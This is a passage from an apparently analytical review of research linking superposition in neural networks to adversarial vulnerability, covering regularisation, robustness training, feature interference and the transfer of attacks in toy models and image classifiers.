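Overlap can also develop without a bottleneck. Stronger weight decay, a common form of regularisation that keeps weights small, reduced the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation in activity from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and observed effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues infer that regularisation may make networks more vulnerable, whereas Tanay and Griffin found that it made linear classifiers less vulnerable. Because the correlation measures the pattern of an attack rather than how easily it succeeds, it doesn't settle whether regularisation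 makes networks more vulnerable.

Class directions had similar overlaps in networks trained from different starting points, and these overlaps often reflected visual similarity, such as that between cats and dogs. This consistency disappeared with a transformer already trained on ImageNet. That model reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its class directions were about evenly spaced, in an order that varied from run to run.

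Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The experiments with known answers support that claim. The researchers also found signs of the same mechanism in image classifiers, but superposition could still be a minor cause there.

### Why resistant networks might use less superposition

Gorton and Lewis found that training against attacks reduces superposition but did not explain why. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that the network loses its non-robust features and so has fewer features to represent.

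Elimadi used the same kind of network, with 100 features and 20 hidden values. At four levels of sparsity, networks trained to resist attacks represented fewer features than ordinary ones. The paper covers only the range where this difference appears. With denser inputs, both kinds dropped most features, and with very sparse inputs, both kept them all.

Elimadi built a dataset with 30 robust features, multiplied by 6, and 70 non-robust features, multiplied by 0.2, to find out which features the networks dropped. The network trained against attacks dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every level of sparsity. The ordinary network dropped none at the two sparsest settings.

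This result is clear, but the experiment's design makes it likely. At the sparsest setting, an active non-robust feature has a value of about 0.19, while the perturbation has a length of about 0.9, so an attack can completely overwhelm the feature. Dropping such a feature also adds little error, because squared errors on the faint features are about 900 times smaller than on the strong ones.

"Non-robust" also means something different here. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, a non-robust feature helps predict the label, but these networks have no labels to predict, and their non-robust features are merely faint. The paper acknowledges that its version is an approximation. The work makes the proposed explanation plausible, but testing it on image classifiers would require identifying the features those classifiers drop.

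### Distortion or an ordinary response to a rare input

In the five-feature example, the network applies the same weights before and after the attack. At the tie, its hidden activity is halfway between the directions of A and B. An input with half a unit of A and half a unit of B would produce the same two hidden values, so no later layer could tell the two inputs apart. Judging by the hidden layer, the network processes the attacked input normally, as if it were ambiguous.

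The input is an unusual combination of a strong A, a little C and a negative amount of E. Such combinations were rare in training, so the network did not need to handle them. Interference is therefore a predictable side effect of an efficient design, and an attack exploits it to cause an error. Larger networks may not follow this pattern as closely, since the PGD attacks on Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 activated far more features than natural images do.

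The relocated-evidence reading also partly fits. C and E did not affect the original decision, but resetting them to zero would restore A's lead of 0.5. As with the linear pixel classifier, a contrastive gradient map would not show this change, because the map for A and B is the same before and after the attack. It marks C and E most strongly even when only A is present.

### Interference and non-robust features

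Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as a complement to existing explanations. In their view, the same feature can be robust or brittle depending on its direction relative to the decision boundary. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a second network can learn something useful from perturbations because these contain interfering combinations of useful features.

The two explanations can still make different predictions. If a perturbation works through non-robust features, it adds patterns that predict the new class in natural data. In the five-feature example, however, most of the effect comes from C and E. Extra evidence for C makes C, not B, more likely to be the right answer. Only the small changes to A and B are real evidence for the new label.

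In photographs, interference between features may be hard to separate from weak but real predictors. Networks often represent similar classes with overlapping directions, so a feature that raises the "cat" score through interference may also occur more often in pictures of cats.

Attacks can transfer between networks simply because the networks' features overlap in the same way. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, 98% of attacks transferred between networks with the same arrangement of features, although none of those attacks changed the correct answer. This also weakens an argument for non-robust features, which is that a perturbation that fools many networks seems to contain evidence they have all learned to use.

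Repeating the relabelling experiment on that task would help distinguish the explanations, because the correct rule is known. A second network would train on attacked inputs with the attacker's labels, then classify clean inputs. If the attacks worked mainly through interference between unrelated classes, the second network should do badly, because most of what it could learn about class B from the perturbations would be about other classes.
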